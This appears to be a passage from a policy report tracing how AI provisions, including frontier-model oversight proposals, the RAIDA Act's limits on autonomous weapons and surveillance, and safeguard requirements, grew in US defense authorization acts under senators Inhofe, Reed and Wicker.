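Section 1638 declared a US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It contained no ban or penalty. The Pentagon already said it would keep humans in control of such decisions, so the section changed little in practice, though a later administration would find it more awkward to drop the commitment.

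The act's separate subtitle on AI, in Title XV, focused more on adoption. It covered research into how people work with AI systems, more computing power for the department, and better budgeting for the data AI needs.

### The 2024 framework on extreme risks

Reed went much further outside the defense bill. In April 2024 he published a framework for the most extreme dangers of AI with Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran and independent senator Angus King. It dealt with the risk that someone could use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or to mount a major cyberattack. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) calls it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with such risks.

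The senators proposed federal oversight at three points. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would have to know who their customers were and report certain uses. Developers would have to notify the government before training a frontier model, and protect the model from theft. They would also need a license to release it, which would require an evaluation of its dangers. The framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that were either broadly capable or designed for a sensitive field such as bioengineering. The senators did not settle on an overseer, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a body drawn from existing ones.

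In December 2024 the four senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which was based on these ideas. They settled the open question by proposing an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The office would set standards for testing and security, review frontier models before release, and block companies from deploying models that lacked adequate safeguards. The bill expired about two weeks later when the Congress ended, and Reed's chairmanship ended at the same time.

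Reed's two aims were harder to reconcile here than in the defense bills. Licensing would apply to the American companies whose speed he was counting on against China, but not to Chinese developers. The bill's title seems meant to answer that objection. A better answer is that a frontier model stolen by China, or used to build a biological weapon, would harm the United States far more than a delay of a few months, though its persuasiveness depends on how likely one thinks such disasters are. The threshold was also open to criticism, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it.

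### The RAIDA Act

On 8 June 2026, Reed, again the committee's ranking member, introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (RAIDA) with Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, prompted the bill, according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against an American technology company.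 Anthropic went to court.

The dispute left a private company's contract terms as one of the few firm limits on how the military could use its AI. Reed and Coons proposed writing limits into law that would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. Reed called the bill "a practical first step", according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons, and said he also wanted international norms for uses of AI that require full human control.

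The text, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence" as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. It would then bar the department from using AI:

- to decide to launch a nuclear weapon;
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, except in activities that comply with existing law;
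- to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment.

Most of the bill is about review. The Pentagon's research chief would have to check each covered system before prototyping or formal development, and again before the forces received it. The first check would cover the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, test plans, and a preliminary legal review. By the second check, the developers would have to show that operators could control the system properly. Approval would last three years. The Pentagon's testing office would also have to try each system under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. Liang points out that the administration had just asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

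The bill has many exceptions, including mines, unarmed vehicles, and defenses that shoot down incoming weapons under an operator's supervision. The most significant exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Pentagon could use such a weapon if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified Congress, and no defense committee objected within 30 days. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) describes this more simply, as a manual override that remains until AI is about as reliable as systems with human crews. The bill's requirement for human control over individual attacks could therefore end as the technology improves.

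The bill's central phrase is also vague. Critics have long complained that the Pentagon's directive never explains what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are. RAIDA defines two levels by how much harm a failure could cause, but it does not say what a person must do at either one. The surveillance ban has a similar weakness, because its exception for activities that comply with existing law could permit much of what its sponsors want to ban. Liang considers the language the committee later took from the bill less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

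Still, unlike the defense acts of Reed's chairmanship, the bill would create a review process that the Pentagon could not abolish on its own. The need for such a process became more pressing on 5 June 2026, three days before the bill's introduction, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomous weapons policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Under the FY2024 act, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about the changes but would not need permission to make them.

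RAIDA has not moved as a separate bill. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists its referral to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June as the last action. Two days later, the committee finished a draft of the FY2027 defense bill that largely follows RAIDA's language, which the Republican majority had accepted into the starting text. Senate Democrats, Reed's own party, then blocked the defense bill on 14 July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's draft.

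## How far AI grew in the bills, and where the chairmen differed

The FY2025 defense act had far more on AI than the FY2019 act, but the growth was uneven and its size depends on what one counts. By one reasonable measure, Inhofe's last act had more on AI than any of Reed's.

### Counting the AI sections

Stanford HAI lists 20 AI sections in the FY2021 act, seven on the Pentagon and 13 on civilian agencies. For Reed's first act, its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists 14. The real drop was steeper, because the institute's descriptions of six of those 14 do not mention AI, covering instead matters such as chip research, printed circuit boards and job categories for software engineers. The FY2021 list, by contrast, leaves out section 808, which let the JAIC make its own purchases and was among the most important AI provisions of that year.

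The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that runs the AGORA database, lists 26 measures related to AI in Reed's last defense authorization act: 22 sections and four measures in a subtitle on AI. The list excludes budget lines for AI programs but includes sections in which AI is a side issue, such as one on protecting the Defense Department's mobile phones, which covers phishing messages produced with AI.

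A stricter count includes only sections with "artificial intelligence" in the heading. This excludes the circuit boards, and anyone can check it against an act's table of contents. It also excludes a few sections that plainly matter, such as the FY2025 reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

The table below applies the stricter rule to eight acts. It adds section 808 to the FY2021 figure and counts each measure in the FY2025 subtitle. The FY2023 figures come from Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. For FY2024, the table counts the five sections in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) and the section that created the CDAO's governing council. For FY2026, the total of 37 comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, and the headings come from a shorter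 list in GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). The heading counts for FY2019, FY2020, FY2024 and FY2026 are minimums because they come from partial lists.

| Act | Chairman | Sections on published list | AI in the heading | Of these, on the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | McCain (Inhofe presiding) | – | 2 | 1 |
| FY2020 | Inhofe | – | 2 | 2 |
| FY2021 | Inhofe | 20 | 17 | 7 |
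| FY2022 | Reed | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| FY2023 | Reed | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| FY2024 | Reed | – | 6 | 6 |
| FY2025 | Reed | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| FY2026 | Wicker | 37 | 15 | 12 |

The number of AI headings fell from 17 in Inhofe's last act to 13 in Reed's last act. But ten of the 17 belonged to the civilian research program that Congress attached to the FY2021 act. The number for the Pentagon alone fell from seven to three, then rose to 12. The Pentagon count is the better guide to the committee's own work, and nearly all of its growth under Reed came in his last two years.

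Two counts of the AI provisions in the FY2023 act differ widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Five defense acts account for 111 of these, or about 22 each. The FY2023 act has the most, so its figure must be above 22, while Stanford lists 14. Of the 11 sections on Stanford's list with AI in the heading, only three concern the Pentagon. The other eight deal with civilian agencies, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard, so that year's peak came largely from other committees' bills.

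Counting sections also gives each one the same weight. Section 1544 of the FY2024 act gave the secretary of defense 120 days to finish 14 tasks, including a plan to put commercial language models on classified networks. It counts as one section, the same as an FY2025 section on distance-learning courses.

The FY2025 act had a lot of AI in it compared with earlier years, but reporters sometimes judged it against what lawmakers had tried to add. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) found "few AI provisions" in the same bill for which Georgetown listed 26. The attempted additions included an AI package that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had been negotiating but never finished. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) likewise notes that the negotiators left out many AI bills.

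### The FY2026 and FY2027 bills

Growth continued after Reed gave up the chair, though probably not as fast as some commentators thought. GovWin's analyst wrote that the FY2026 act had "nearly triple" the previous year's number of AI measures. The analyst lists 20 sections relevant to contractors, which would mean about seven in FY2025, too few by any count in the table. Georgetown's count rose by about two-fifths, from 26 to 37. Basumallik and colleagues count "nearly two dozen" AI provisions in the FY2026 act. The Pentagon figure, counted by heading, did not rise, although the FY2026 list is incomplete.

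Some of the new sections covered subjects that earlier acts had barely touched. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days. It also created a committee of senior officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier draft defined that term but the final act does not. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could become a formality, because it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

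The FY2027 bill may go further on autonomous weapons. The House version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate committee's version, which draws on Reed's RAIDA Act, is much more detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, both drafts also cover the reporting of AI incidents, the use of AI agents and competition among suppliers. In *NDAA AI Provisions Fall Short of Building an AI-Forward War Department* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urged lawmakers to strengthen the House text.

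Reed influenced the bill, but his party still found it hard to support. The committee approved it 18 to 9, according to its *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The vote the year before was 26 to 1. Reed called the bill a necessary step and said he would "keep fighting to improve the bill". Senate Democrats blocked it in July, and the House and Senate had not merged their versions by mid-October.

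### Who drafted the provisions

The idea for Eric Schmidt's commission, the NSCAI, came from the House. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats, introduced a bill to create it on 20 March 2018, more than two months before the Senate committee reported its own defense bill. Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) shows that her bill never received a vote. Its substance became law through the defense act instead. At the February 2021 hearing, Reed introduced the commission as a body "established by this committee", which was fair in a loose sense because his committee helped negotiate that act.

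The National AI Initiative, the civilian program in Inhofe's last defense act as chairman, owed even less to the Senate committee. House Science Committee Republicans credit it to that committee's leaders, Republican Frank Lucas and Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson. Their bill reached the House in March 2020 and was in the House's defense bill by July. The text in the Congressional Record (2020) suggests that the program was added to the act late, since the opening section refers to four divisions but lists five, with the AI program last. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) called the act's AI provisions the most substantial federal AI legislation up to then. Inhofe probably contributed to the civilian program mainly by accepting its inclusion.

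The Senate committee has a much better claim to section 238 of the FY2019 act, which gave the Pentagon its AI coordinator and its legal definition of AI. Section 226 of the Senate's version of that year's bill had the same title, "joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities". That version was the committee's own text, S. 2987, which the Senate substituted for the House bill (Congressional Research Service, 2018). A draft provision in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515* (2018) would have addressed a similar problem differently, by setting up a council to oversee AI policy.

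The Senate committee produced the provision that later acts have relied on most before either Inhofe or Reed became chairman. The senator or staff member who wrote section 226 remains unknown.

### The commission and ChatGPT

The NSCAI probably did more than either chairman to put AI into the bills, but the act that followed its final report had only three sections with AI in the heading. The larger FY2021 act had passed before the report came out, and the commission had timed an earlier set of proposals to that act. In its *First Quarter Recommendations*, the NSCAI proposed to pay for its defense ideas by moving money within the existing total, which made them easier for the armed services committees to accept.

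The final report's effect is clearer in what Congress required of agencies. The FY2022 act required the Pentagon to respond to each recommendation, and the FY2023 act required the White House budget office to consider the report when advising agencies on AI. Both sections kept the commission's proposals under consideration after the commission had closed.

ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made generative AI widely known, came out on 30 November 2022. The Senate passed the FY2023 act about two weeks later, too soon for the chatbot to explain that year's peak. Its influence is plain in the FY2024 act, where four of the five sections in the AI subtitle deal at least partly with generative AI or the large models behind it, a subject that hardly featured in earlier acts. The draft that Reed's committee approved in July 2023 already contained AI provisions, which *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik,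 Alexander and Titus, 2023) began following.

Other AI bills kept failing, which also pushed proposals toward the defense act. Kraus writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has gone through the defense act. A chairman of either party would have faced that pressure, and the FY2026 act suggests Wicker did. Reed and Inhofe could still have kept much of this material out but chose not to.

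### AI and conventional weapons

Inhofe and Reed held almost the same position at the February 2021 hearing, which offers the fairest comparison because both men prepared statements on the same subject. Reed spoke of "balancing modernization with near-term readiness and force structure". Inhofe wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology more quickly while "maintaining near-term readiness". Their statements from different years sound further apart. Inhofe said in 2019 that the military had more urgent needs than AI, and Reed called two years later for much faster adoption.

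Most of the apparent difference between Inhofe and Reed is therefore a matter of timing. By May 2021 Inhofe was saying that the country "certainly" needed to invent and adopt advanced technologies faster. Reed never placed AI above conventional weapons, as his 2022 floor speech showed.

They may have differed more on where the money should come from. In 2021 Inhofe was still complaining that "insufficient and uncertain funding" had held the military back. In 2023 Reed accepted that the Pentagon would have to retire some older weapons to afford new ones. That is harder for a senator to say, because bases and factories depend on the older weapons. But Inhofe had left the Senate by then, and the bills from Reed's years as chairman also raised spending, so there is little evidence of a settled disagreement.

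### Whether China was ahead

In February 2021, Reed and Inhofe differed over whether the United States had already lost part of its technological lead. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of the February hearing, Reed describes China as trying to undercut "our current technological superiority". Inhofe wrote the same day that the United States was "already behind or falling behind" in some fields. Both statements could be true, since Inhofe was also thinking of hypersonic weapons and 5G networks.

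Three months later, Inhofe (2021) went further in *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Jim Inhofe*, telling the committee that according to the NSCAI the Chinese "will dominate us — as soon as 2025 — if we don't change course".

Inhofe's claim was stronger than the commission's case. In a February preview of the commission's report, Schmidt had written that China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower" within a decade. He thought China was already ahead in certain applications. Inhofe changed "could" to "will" and shortened the decade to four years. He may have taken 2025 from Schmidt's target date for higher AI research spending. The final report, in a passage quoted in GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*, warned that the US government was "not organizing or investing to win the technology competition". That passage concerns American preparation and gives no date for Chinese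 dominance.

The prediction did not come true for AI models. In late 2026 American companies make the strongest ones, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Schmidt's version could still come true, because the gap is small and his decade runs to 2031. Inhofe's prediction also applied only if the country did not change course, and it did to some extent. But private companies built the American models mostly with their own money, so little of the lead can be credited to the defense acts of these years.

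Military use is harder to judge. A country can have better models but be slower to give them to its forces, which was the commission's main worry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the military access to models from companies such as Google and xAI, only in December 2025. According to Kraus, Hegseth then set out to make the US military an "AI-first" force. These announcements about access and ambition do not show how well either country would fight with AI. Congress still treats that question as open. It has told the Pentagon's new steering committee to assess how far rival countries' AI is likely to advance. In 2021, the year of Inhofe's warning, Congress ordered a comparison of American and Chinese work on five military technologies, but AI was not among them, according to Stanford's summary.

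### Safeguards

Both chairmen's acts contain safeguards, which became stricter over time. In the FY2021 act, Congress asked the Pentagon to assess whether it could buy AI ethically. Section 1544 of the FY2024 act required a process for checking the AI the Pentagon already used against a testing framework. If a system failed and nobody could fix it, the Pentagon had to stop using it until someone could. The same section called for clearer guidance on the role of people when AI helps to plan lethal operations, and section 1545 required a study that included the unexpected behavior of several AI systems working together.

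Inhofe left the Senate in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and never had to vote on rules for the kind of model that Reed's 2024 framework covered. Reed proposed nothing so strict in 2021. That change therefore doesn't show that Reed cared about safety and Inhofe did not.

Even so, there is some sign that the two chairmen really differed. At the February 2021 hearing, Reed argued for testing and predictable systems, while Inhofe's statement dealt with speed, readiness and the Pentagon's culture. Inhofe's 2019 essay and May 2021 statement do not mention AI safeguards either. He may have supported the ethics review in his last defense act, or accepted it as part of a deal with a Democratic House. Reed repeatedly put his name to safeguards, including in bills with little chance of passing.

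Party explains only part of this. Two Republican senators joined Reed's 2024 framework, and under Wicker, Congress required the Pentagon to report any waiver of its autonomous weapons policy within 30 days. Stronger resistance has come from the Pentagon, whose January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Kraus, states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what its makers intend.
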